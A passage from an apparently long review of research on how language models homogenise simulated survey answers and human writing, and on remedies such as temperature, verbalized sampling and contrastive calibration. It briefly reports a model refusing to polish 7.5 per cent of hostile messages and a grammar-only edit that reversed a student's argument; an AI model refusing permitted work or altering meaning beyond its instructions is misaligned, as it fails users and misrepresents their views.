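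The effects that did appear were often too large, averaging 1.43 times the original size. GPT-4 also produced significant results for 71.6 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Low variety could cause much of this, because researchers usually measure an effect relative to the spread of the answers. If two conditions differ by 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.33. If the standard deviation falls by 30 per cent and the averages stay the same, the effect rises to 0.48, which is 1.43 times as large.

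Cui and colleagues found that 97 per cent of GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones, which is another sign of low variety, but a weak one. They collected 1.5 times as many answers as the original studies did, which alone would narrow a typical interval by about 18 per cent, even if GPT-4's answers varied as much as people's.

### Newer models

Even with more capable models, simulated opinions still vary too little. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken the World Values Survey, and generated 30 simulated respondents per person with each of their two methods. The questions included eight on the effects of immigration and 19 on whether certain acts are ever justifiable. The average simulated answers were moderately accurate, but they varied less than the human answers. The researchers also mapped which answers tended to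 come from the same people, and the simulated map looked little like the human one.

A model could match the distribution of human answers to every question and still produce unrealistic respondents. Suppose half of a town wants both less immigration and lower taxes, and the other half wants neither. A model could produce one half that wants only less immigration and another that wants only lower taxes. Each question would still split 50/50, but no simulated respondent would hold the same pair of views as anyone in the town.

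Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, matched each real respondent to the simulated one whose answers were closest overall. All six models they tested on two American surveys left some kinds of people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the human percentages, as if a person's views on different questions were unrelated. A standard statistical model of how the answers relate to each other, fitted to the human data, did better than every language model in every setting tested. Both programs had the advantage of using the survey results, which nobody would have before running the survey. Still, a simulation that does worse than unrelated answers is a poor guide to the kinds of people in a population.

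### When past resemblance justifies use

Supporters and critics disagree about how much a good match with past human results proves. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that human data have serious limits too. Journals favour striking results, and many well-known findings in psychology did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. A model that contradicts a published study may therefore be right, while one that agrees with it may be repeating its mistake.

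Many researchers show that a model matches people on some questions, then trust it on related ones. Some propose using it to simulate people who are hard to survey, or past opinions. Hullman and colleagues argue that a match on some questions can't by itself justify this. The model's training data may have included the test questions or their results, in which case its performance on them reveals little about how it would do on new questions. Of 53 studies in an earlier review, only one compared a model with people on new material.

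Hullman and colleagues also object that a model's errors can distort comparisons between groups even when its answers are accurate on average, and this would apply even to a model that had never seen the questions. Suppose a model overestimates support for immigration by five points among Democrats and underestimates it by five among Republicans. If the groups are equally large, the overall average is exactly right, but the gap between the parties is ten points too wide. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate still biased an estimated relationship by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. To rule out such distortion, a researcher would need the human answers that the model's answers were meant to replace.

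A more cautious approach is to simulate first and then test the most promising ideas on people. The model's mistakes then waste time and money but do not become findings. This approach can still mislead when the true effects are small, as they often are in social science. In one set of simulations that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a human sample and correct statistically for the model's errors. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* is more critical and counts substituting model data for human evidence among its fallacies.

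The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular use than in general, because some uses need only rough averages and others need the full range of opinion.

| Use | What has to be right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of several messages to test | Relative size of average effects | Correlations with human effects of about 0.5 and 0.85 in two large comparisons cited by Hullman and colleagues |
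| Estimating average opinion | The average | Moderately accurate for GPT-5.4 in Singapore |
| Deciding how many people an experiment needs | Effect size and spread | Effects too large, spread too small |
| Comparing social groups | Errors of the same size and direction in every group | Errors differ by group |
| Finding out who objects to a policy, and why | Minority views | Often missing |
| Sorting people into types | Combinations of answers | Worse than simple statistical methods |

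The case for simulation is therefore best for early work on average effects, and worst for research on prejudice or minority opinion.

Researchers have little reason to name a race or gender in the prompt if they only want a wide range of ideas, such as ways a new app could go wrong, and do not need the answers to represent anyone. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that describing a person through everyday details, such as a favourite meal or a cat called George, produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. Another drawback of naming an identity was that GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

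## When people write with a model's help

A simulated respondent replaces the person entirely. More often, people write with a model's help and can reject its suggestions. How similar their texts become depends on the kind of help and how much of it they accept.

| Kind of help | What the model supplies | Why different writers' texts can converge |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A plot, theme or argument | Writers develop similar ideas, though in their own words |
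| Suggested phrases | The next few words | Writers accept the same likely continuations |
| Polishing | A revision of a finished draft | One style replaces many personal habits |
| Full draft | The whole text | Writers submit versions of the model's usual answer |

Simple arithmetic shows why the amount matters so much. Suppose a share a of each text comes from the model, and treat a text's vector as the weighted average of its human and model parts. The similarity between two writers' texts is then roughly

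(1 − a)² × H + 2a(1 − a) × X + a² × M

Here H is the similarity between two people's own passages, M the similarity between two of the model's passages, and X the similarity between a person's passage and the model's. If H and X are 0.5 and M is 0.8, two texts score 0.503 when the model writes a tenth of each, 0.54 when it writes 35 per cent and 0.74 when it writes 90 per cent. The extra similarity grows with the square of a, the model's share of each text, so it should stay small until the model writes a large share.

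### Suggested phrases and ideas

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers to write 300 short opinion essays. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 (a base model) and one with suggestions from InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback). The writers accepted about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

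Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped more in their main points than essays written alone, with average scores of 0.166 and 0.154. Essays written with GPT-3 scored 0.158, which was not significantly different from essays written alone, although a small real effect is possible. The passages people wrote themselves were as varied as text written without a model, so the convergence came from the text InstructGPT supplied. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows what a model writes.

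Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, studied writers who got ideas, rather than phrases, from a model. Readers found these writers' short stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than stories written without the model's ideas, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with. But the stories written with the model's ideas were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

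Suggestions can also make one group's writing more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking for leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which often included pizza, sushi or Christmas. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

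With suggestions, the Indian participants moved towards the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, while the Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's Western bias. Part of it may instead arise because the Indian participants took 53 per cent of their text from the suggestions, compared with 42 per cent for the Americans. Some essays also appear in more than one of the 6,960 pairs in the main comparison, so these differences are less certain than the statistics imply.

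*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. It found that using AI made people's work more similar by a small but statistically significant amount, which publication bias did not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations, about the same as the gap in similarity between GPT-3.5's texts about African Americans and its texts about White Americans.

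An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), but it included only six results from four studies. The smaller estimate is more credible because it draws on ten times as many results.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they could answer almost anything, such as when listing uses for a paperclip. A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike for a while after they stop using the model, but de Rooij and Biskjaer regard this as preliminary. All the tasks were creative, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to what happens when people write opinions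 about social groups.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared stories written under three divisions of labour between writer and model. The more creative work the model did, the less the stories drew on personal experience and the more often they were fantasy, crime or science fiction. But individual stories were also more varied, mixing an average of 4.07 genres when the model did most of the work, compared with 3.45 when people wrote without a model.

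### Before and after ChatGPT

These experiments do not show whether public writing as a whole has become more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for such a change. Their three studies used seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts, mostly stories from a Reddit forum (318,490), local news articles from Patch (379,583) and abstracts of computer science papers (80,238).

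They gave each text a score for the complexity of its vocabulary and grammar, then calculated how much the scores varied each month from January 2018. Their statistical model was

Variance = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × (1 after ChatGPT's launch, otherwise 0) + b₃ × time since launch

In this model, b₁ is the existing trend, b₂ is any sudden jump at the launch, and b₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The trend turned downwards or became steeper in all three sources, but only the news articles also showed a sudden drop. In the abstracts, variance had already been falling for years. After the launch it fell nearly three times as fast, so more than a third of the later decline was a continuation of the earlier trend.

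Sourati and colleagues also used a Granger test to check whether the share of texts that looked AI-written helped predict later variance beyond what past variance could predict. They found a link for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 months of history for each series, which required estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The news test had even less data to spare, so its failure to find a link is little evidence for or against one.

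A Granger test can show that one series helps predict another, but not that it causes it. New writers may have joined Reddit, or researchers may have turned to different subjects, around the time ChatGPT spread. There was no comparable site without AI to rule this out. Several of the complexity measures, such as the share of distinct words in a text, also depend on text length, which has misled earlier research on Reddit. The AI detector flags predictable text, so if people began to write more predictably for some other reason, the estimated use of AI would rise as the variance fell. The comparison does establish the timing, which fits what models do in experiments.

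In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose instead that models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. They compared personal statements from 372,793 college applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The two accounts could both be correct, because Sourati and colleagues measured complexity, not ideas. Fresh wording also helps a college application in a way that it doesn't help an abstract.

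### Style, and clues to who wrote a text

To isolate the effect of rewriting, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, which corresponds to a drop of only 11 to 29 per cent in the standard deviation. However, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 per cent.

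Rewriting affects some features of a text much more than others. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini revised 1,375 student essays in response to three different requests, and GPT-5 graded the results. The variance in how well the essays held together fell by 68 to 78 per cent, but the number of viewpoints per essay varied more between students than before. Variance in depth of argument depended on the request. It fell by 47 per cent when the model was asked simply to improve the essay, and rose by 89 per cent when it was asked to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments.

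Variation in style also carries information about writers. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. The texts labeled with age, gender and party were speeches in the US Congress, and the labels for other traits came from questionnaires. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a classifier's guesses that are right with the share of actual cases it finds.

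| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers were never much better than guessing, so a fall of five to nine points removed between a third and most of what they could detect. They also erred in particular directions, more often attributing rewritten texts to people who were older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. A researcher comparing the two parties' language after such editing would therefore have more trouble recognising Republicans than Democrats.

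A more detailed analysis tested known links between kinds of words and traits. In the original texts, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, and most of this difference disappeared after rewriting. The link between neuroticism and negative words did not weaken. But some of the links that the paper lists as lost barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to stop being statistically significant. Counting which links remain significant therefore overstates how much rewriting weakened them.

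### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves content, because 87 per cent of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their originals. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They randomly assigned 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, either alone or with access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who relied heavily on the model, the share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher than among people who wrote alone. In relative terms, that would raise a share of 30 per cent, for example, to 51 per cent.

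Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. The 28 participants who used the model lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of the control group, as expected if the effect depends on how much of the text the model writes.

The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have produced neutral essays without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would have avoided this problem. The result for heavy users is plausible because assistants often present both sides of a question, but some of the increase may reflect who the heavy users were.

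Abdulhai and colleagues' second test does not depend on how people choose to use a model. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had revised after experts commented on them. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions on a map of the embeddings. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in much the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

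In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument. The student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, and dropped the "perhaps". The experts' comments asked for changes to claims and evidence, which could have led the models to change more than the grammar they were asked to fix. But the comments are unlikely to be the main cause, since Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments reduced the convergence.

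The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Two essays whose vectors are at right angles have a similarity of 0. If a model turns each vector 18 degrees towards the other, each rewrite has a similarity of 0.95 to its original, but the similarity between the two essays rises to 0.59. A model can therefore keep each text close to its original while making different writers' texts much more alike.

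The kinds of text also differ. A model can rephrase a story or an abstract and keep all its events or results, but the content of an opinion essay includes which side the writer takes and how firmly. Embeddings measure stance poorly, so an edit that changes a "no" to a "not yet" may barely affect the score. Sourati and colleagues had four people from their own team compare 20 pairs of texts. These raters found almost no differences in content, but all 20 originals were Reddit stories.

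The maps in the second paper are also imperfect evidence of a change in meaning. They reduce each essay's vector to the two dimensions that account for most of the variation among the drafts, so a change that all the edited essays share can easily dominate the maps, even if it is a change of style. Even minimal edits cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, which would move every essay in a similar way without altering its argument. The examples of reversed claims are better evidence, but Abdulhai and colleagues do not say how often such reversals occurred. The safest conclusion is that polishing usually keeps the subject and the main facts but can weaken or change the writer's position.

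### Noise, and information about the writer

Writing can lose some variation without becoming harder to understand. If one person types three exclamation marks after everything and another does so only when furious, deleting the marks removes information only from the second person's messages. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, separate the loss of noise from the loss of information by treating polishing as a channel between a writer and a reader.

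They started with messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity (roughly, how hostile or abusive a comment is) and politeness. Four open models polished the messages. The readers were smaller language models that Chen and Chen had trained to predict the human ratings from unpolished text. Their main measure is

Retention = correlation between readings of polished messages and the ratings / correlation between readings of the originals and the ratings

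Retention of 100 per cent means that the reader can rank writers as well after polishing as before. The table gives results for the heaviest and lightest of the four editors. It also includes a control in which a program translated each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | German and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words changed | 36% | 10% | 21% |
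| Toxicity retained | 42% | 94% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| Distress retained | 86% | 101% | 98% |
| Emotional intensity retained | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Empathy retained | 95% | 105% | 100% |
| Irony retained | 101% | 101% | 97% |
| Topic retained | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Llama removed much of the hostility and rudeness but kept nearly everything else. For example, it changed a comment that "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to say that another incident was only a matter of time. Across all the tests, toxicity retention fell by an average of 9.7 points for each additional 10 per cent of words changed. At that rate, retention would have fallen by about 35 points for Llama and 20 for the translation program, but it actually fell by 58 and 8. Even if Llama edited toxic messages somewhat more than others, which words it changed must matter as well as how many.

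The correlation between the reader's scores and the human ratings was 0.83 for original messages, so toxicity accounted for about 69 per cent of the variance in the scores (0.83 squared) and the other 31 per cent was noise. According to Chen and Chen, Llama removed 95 per cent of the variance due to toxicity and 11 per cent of the noise. That leaves 3.4 points of variance due to toxicity and 27.6 of noise, which implies a correlation of about 0.33, close to the 0.345 they measured. An editor that removed half the noise and none of the variance due to toxicity would also make the scores more uniform, but it would raise the correlation to about 0.90. A fall in variance alone therefore does not show that readers have lost information.

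A reader might learn to allow for polishing. When Chen and Chen retrained their readers on polished messages, the correlation for toxicity rose from 0.345 to 0.533, recovering 39 per cent of the loss. For politeness, the readers recovered 54 per cent. A general language model that was only told about the polishing recovered 6 per cent of its own loss on toxicity. Chen and Chen conclude that most of the loss is permanent, because messages of different hostility had become nearly the same text. A more capable reader trained on more than 4,000 examples might recover more, so the remaining 61 per cent for toxicity is an upper estimate of what polishing destroyed.

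Llama's losses were concentrated in the most hostile messages. It removed profanity from 82 per cent of the messages that contained any, and refused to rewrite 7.5 per cent of the messages in the toxicity set, nearly all of them very hostile. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who looks for the most hostile tenth of writers when half of all writers use the model to polish their messages. The moderator found 73 per cent of the hostile writers who had not used the model but only 6 per cent of those who had.

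Whether this is harmful depends on who needs the information. Someone who asks a model to polish an angry message may want to sound less angry, and the recipient is probably glad. But a researcher who asks residents about immigrants needs to know who is angry. Polishing a resident's complaint about rents might preserve the point about rents but remove the anger, which could mask differences between groups just as pasted answers can.

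Fluent polishing need not have this effect. Qwen3-14B, the mild editor, removed profanity from only 26 per cent of the messages that contained it and kept at least 94 per cent of every social signal. But it did so largely by changing little, so writers who want extensive improvements may find the loss harder to avoid. The study also tested only fairly small open models on English messages, and did not have people read the polished text.

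### Whether polishing makes text more positive

Polishing appears to reduce a text's hostility more reliably than it makes the text cheerful. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had language models improve argumentative texts and found no general positivity bias. With their strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, 46 per cent of the texts became more negative, 27 per cent became more positive, and the rest changed by less than a fifth of their original score. Average sentiment fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1.

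That overall change is tiny. Huber and Niklaus classified each shift relative to the text's original score, so a text that started at 0.10 would count as more negative if it fell below 0.08. The originals were mildly positive on average, and the model mostly moved them closer to neutral. Very short German texts instead became much more positive, though they were scored with a different sentiment tool.

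Abdulhai and colleagues used some of the same student essays and got a different result by counting emotional words. General revisions by their three models increased positive words by 37 to 54 per cent and negative words by 24 to 38 per cent. The two studies used different models, instructions and measures, so it is not clear which difference matters most. A revision can contain more emotional words and still be neutral overall, if the positive and negative words balance or the essay no longer takes a side.

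Chen and Chen's results are also mixed. Readers could still tell positive from negative messages after polishing, with 99 or 100 per cent retention for every model. They judged the rudest fifth of messages 0.70 standard deviations more polite after Llama's edits, but calm messages more distressed. The clearest change in tone is the loss of hostility, both in polishing and in answers to survey questions about groups.

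When the task is to judge something, drafts written entirely by a model may be more favourable than those written by people. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, where a detector classified 21 per cent of reviews as AI-written. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI-written review, and scores in the AI-written reviews were a point higher on average. Differences between papers can't explain this, but reviewers who break the conference's ban on AI-written reviews may be less careful or more lenient than others. The AI-written reviews also focused less on clarity and importance, and more on whether other researchers could reproduce the work.

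### What writers gain

People accept these changes because the help is often good. In a blind comparison by Huber and Niklaus, two reviewers preferred Llama's improved versions of arguments to the originals 79 per cent of the time. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 66 per cent of the texts, so the 79 per cent figure is a rough estimate. In the student essays, a simple request for improvement raised the average grade from 2.69 to 4.55 out of 6. GPT-5 graded the essays and may have been too generous, because a related model had edited them.

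Some of the uniformity comes from weak essays getting better. Inoshita and colleagues divided the essays into three groups by how well they originally held together. After a simple request for improvement, the weakest group's average rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 and the strongest group's from 3.49 to 4.12. The weak essays caught up, which removed nearly all the variation between the groups. But the essays with the most original structure became less original, falling from 2.86 to 2.05 on that measure.

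The benefit may be greatest for people writing in a second language, who can have a clear argument but lack the words for it. In a trial of 150 Chinese university students by Shi and colleagues, cited by Inoshita and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT earned higher writing scores than both the control group and students who used an older automated tool. But they became less able to picture themselves as good writers in their second language. Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions cut writing time by 35 per cent for Indian participants and 30 per cent for Americans, although the Indian participants had to correct them more often.

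Writers can also be safer when their text gives fewer clues to their identity. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that these clues make surveillance and discrimination easier. A job applicant may be better off if an employer can't guess her age or background from her letter, even though a researcher studying how people write would want to keep those clues.

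## What restores variation, and what it costs

It is easy to make a model's answers more varied, but much harder to make them vary as people's answers do. Suppose that 80 per cent of a town's homeowners and 40 per cent of its tenants think immigrants have been good for the town. If the two groups are equally large, 60 per cent of the town agrees. If 95 per cent of a model's answers are yes, they are too uniform. Choosing each answer by coin toss would make the answers slightly more varied than the town's, but they would contain no information about the town. If 60 per cent of the model's answers are yes for both groups, the overall spread is right, but the answers don't show the difference between homeowners and tenants.

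A good remedy should reproduce the human distribution of answers, including which people hold which views and which views tend to go together. Few studies apply a test this strict. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes its own training method, criticizes most evaluations for measuring diversity or quality in isolation. Measuring both would be an improvement, but answers can be varied and well written and still misrepresent the population.

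### Turning up the temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it mostly adds noise. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two faults in how models assign probabilities to the next word. Models give nearly all the probability to a few suitable words, which is why GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They also rank the other suitable words among thousands of unsuitable ones, so a higher temperature makes both more likely.

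A model might give one suitable word a probability of 94 per cent, ten other suitable words 0.5 per cent each, and 10,000 unsuitable words a combined 1 per cent.

| Temperature | Usual word | Ten other suitable words | Unsuitable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 86% |

At temperature 2, the ten neglected words are hardly more likely than they were at the start, and most of the output is nonsense.

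Top-p and similar settings are meant to prevent this by excluding words below some rank, but no cutoff can separate suitable from unsuitable words if the two are mixed together. To see how mixed they are, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Qwen3.5 35B continue a story from each of many possible next words, and another model judged whether the results made sense. The share of suitable words dropped sharply as they included lower-ranked ones, but more suitable words still appeared far down the list. Larger models did only slightly better.

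The losses also multiply over a long answer. If a cutoff that keeps out nonsense also removes a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only 11 per cent of the good answers remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that every cutoff rule has this problem when suitable and unsuitable words are mixed at many steps. But their measure of diversity treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which makes sense when a model is asked to name a random city but not when it is asked for opinions.

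Raising the temperature works better on multiple-choice questions, where it can't make the model produce nonsense. Turning a 95/5 split into 60/40 takes a temperature of about 7.3. But no temperature can make the less likely option the more likely one, so this can't match the human answers if most people chose the option the model rates less likely. Changing the temperature also didn't remove the benevolence bias that Li and colleagues measured.

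### Names and interviews in place of labels

A researcher who wants less stereotyped answers can change how the prompt describes the person. Lutz and colleagues compared three ways of indicating a group: a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), a label with its category ("a person of gender female"), and a title with a surname ("Ms Garcia"). They combined each with three ways of assigning the role. The prompt told the model it was the person, asked it to think of the person, or began an interview in which the person had already answered questions about race and gender.

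All five models used fewer of the words that set a group's self-descriptions apart when the prompt used a name or an interview. These prompts generally made the descriptions more varied too, though not in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The prompt also had a large effect on how often models switched language for Hispanic personas. When told to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions in a language other than English, but it wrote all of them in English when given the same label in an interview. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, and switched language slightly more often in interviews.

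Fewer stereotyped words do not guarantee more accurate opinions. A model that ignored the surname would write much the same description for everyone and so score very well on stereotyping. Lutz and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 100 survey questions with those of real members of each group. They measured how far the answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. For OLMo 2 7B, the best of the five models, the average distance was 0.14 when the prompt assigned a labelled role directly and 0.12 in an interview. With names it was 0.14 in every format, so using names reduced stereotypes but did not bring the opinions closer to people's.

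The two models whose descriptions did not become more varied did worse than random answers, which had a distance of 0.25. Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the majority opinion, but it gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88 per cent of cases, and changing the prompt is unlikely to fix probabilities that extreme.

Names can also introduce errors. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues used only the most common surnames in US census data, which may represent a narrow part of each group. They recommend the interview format but call names an "ethically fraught tool", and they do not advocate using either to replace human respondents.

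### Asking for several answers at once

If a language model is asked for a joke about coffee, its most likely answer is the same joke every time, but if it is asked for five jokes, its most likely answer is a list of five different ones. *Verbalized Sampling*, the 2025 paper that attributed uniformity partly to raters' preference for familiar text, uses this difference to get more varied answers. The user asks the model for, say, five answers with the probability of each. This needs no training and no access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works with any chatbot.

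Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The table shows the average diversity of meaning across the models they tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

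The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for single answers did, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. People who rated pairs of texts also found more variety with the method, though for jokes they saw almost no difference between the two kinds of list (2.93 and 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4). Users can also ask for answers whose probability is below a chosen threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied answers.

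Most of the gain comes from asking for several answers, and it is less clear how much asking for their probabilities adds. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with a known set of many correct answers and allowed up to 100 answers each. GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with a plain list, but 87.2 per cent when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stating probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent. Probabilities may still help with poems and stories, which have no known set of answers.

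The most relevant test for social research simulated conversations in which one person urges another to give money to a children's charity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play the person being persuaded, and compared the donations with those in 200 real conversations. At each turn the model proposed several replies, and a program picked one. This method brought the donations closer to people's than ordinary prompting did, and the simulated donors sometimes resisted or changed their minds. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations. The simulated replies were still harder to read than people's.

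The donation comparison is better evidence than a diversity score because it uses a human distribution as the standard. But a donation is a single number, and the comparison does not show whether the right people gave. Readers may also mistake the stated probabilities for facts about a population. If a model lists five opinions about immigrants and gives the hostile one a probability of 0.1, the list shows that the model can write a hostile opinion, but nobody has checked whether a tenth of residents hold it.

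Asking for a list made the writing somewhat worse, especially in smaller models. In larger models, adding step-by-step reasoning or spreading the request over several turns removed the loss and improved quality.

### Correcting the answer probabilities

If a model leans towards kind answers whoever it is imitating, a researcher can measure that lean and take some of it out. Li and colleagues call their method contrastive calibration. They ask each survey question twice, once with the description of a respondent and once with a neutral prompt that says only "You are a survey respondent." They then divide the first set of probabilities by the second, raised to a power α:

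P*(answer) ∝ P(answer given the persona) / P(answer given the neutral prompt)^α

The results no longer add up to 1, so the last step divides each by their total. The correction changes nothing when α is 0 and removes the neutral preference entirely when α is 1.

Suppose the model gives a favourable answer about immigrants 80 per cent of the time for a certain persona and 90 per cent of the time with the neutral prompt. At α = 0.5, the favourable answer has a weight of 0.8 / √0.9 = 0.843 and the hostile one 0.2 / √0.1 = 0.632. Dividing each weight by their total gives 57 and 43 per cent. At α = 1, the weights are 0.889 and 2, which give 31 and 69 per cent. If 60 per cent of the real group are favourable, the half-strength correction is nearly right, while the full correction makes a mostly favourable group appear mostly hostile.

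The next table applies the same neutral split of 90/10 to three personas.

| Persona's original split | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 86/14 | 68/32 |
| 90/10 | 75/25 | 50/50 |
| 80/20 | 57/43 | 31/69 |

In the middle row, where the persona makes no difference, full correction produces an even split. The method therefore assumes that people without any special characteristics are equally likely to choose every answer. But on some questions nearly everyone agrees, and the model's neutral preference may be accurate. The correction also widens the gap between the first and last personas, from 15 points to 29 and then 37. If the original gap came from a stereotype, the correction would exaggerate that stereotype.

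By Li and colleagues' measure, the method worked well on the survey questions. For Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought all six categories of benevolence close to the human average, while several fell below it at α = 1. The same α brought GPT-4.1 mini close to the human average on all four sources of questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correction lowered benevolence throughout, most where the bias had been largest.

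That measure concerns average benevolence, which can be right even if the answers vary too little or too much, or if the wrong people give the hostile ones. Lowering benevolence is also a mistake where a model already scores below people, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did on average for willingness to help others and for charitable interpretations of their motives. If a model gives one option a probability of 99.9 per cent under both prompts, the half-strength correction only reduces it to 97 per cent.

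The method requires access to the probabilities of the answer options, which some companies don't provide. It also works only for multiple-choice questions, so it can't restore the complaints missing from open answers. To choose α properly, a researcher has to compare the results with some human answers.

### Changing what training rewards

Preference tuning can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a slight majority of raters preferred, so several researchers have changed the tuning method. Slocum and colleagues developed Soft Preference Learning, which rewards both varied output and answers that raters like, and penalizes text that was unlikely under the base model. Developers can adjust the reward for variety and the penalty separately.

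Let w be the weight of the bonus for variety. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and a share s of raters prefers the first, the first answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to s^(1/w). If 80 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, the model gives it almost every time at w = 0.1, a typical setting. The model gives it 94 per cent of the time at w = 0.5 and 80 per cent at w = 1, which matches the raters' split.

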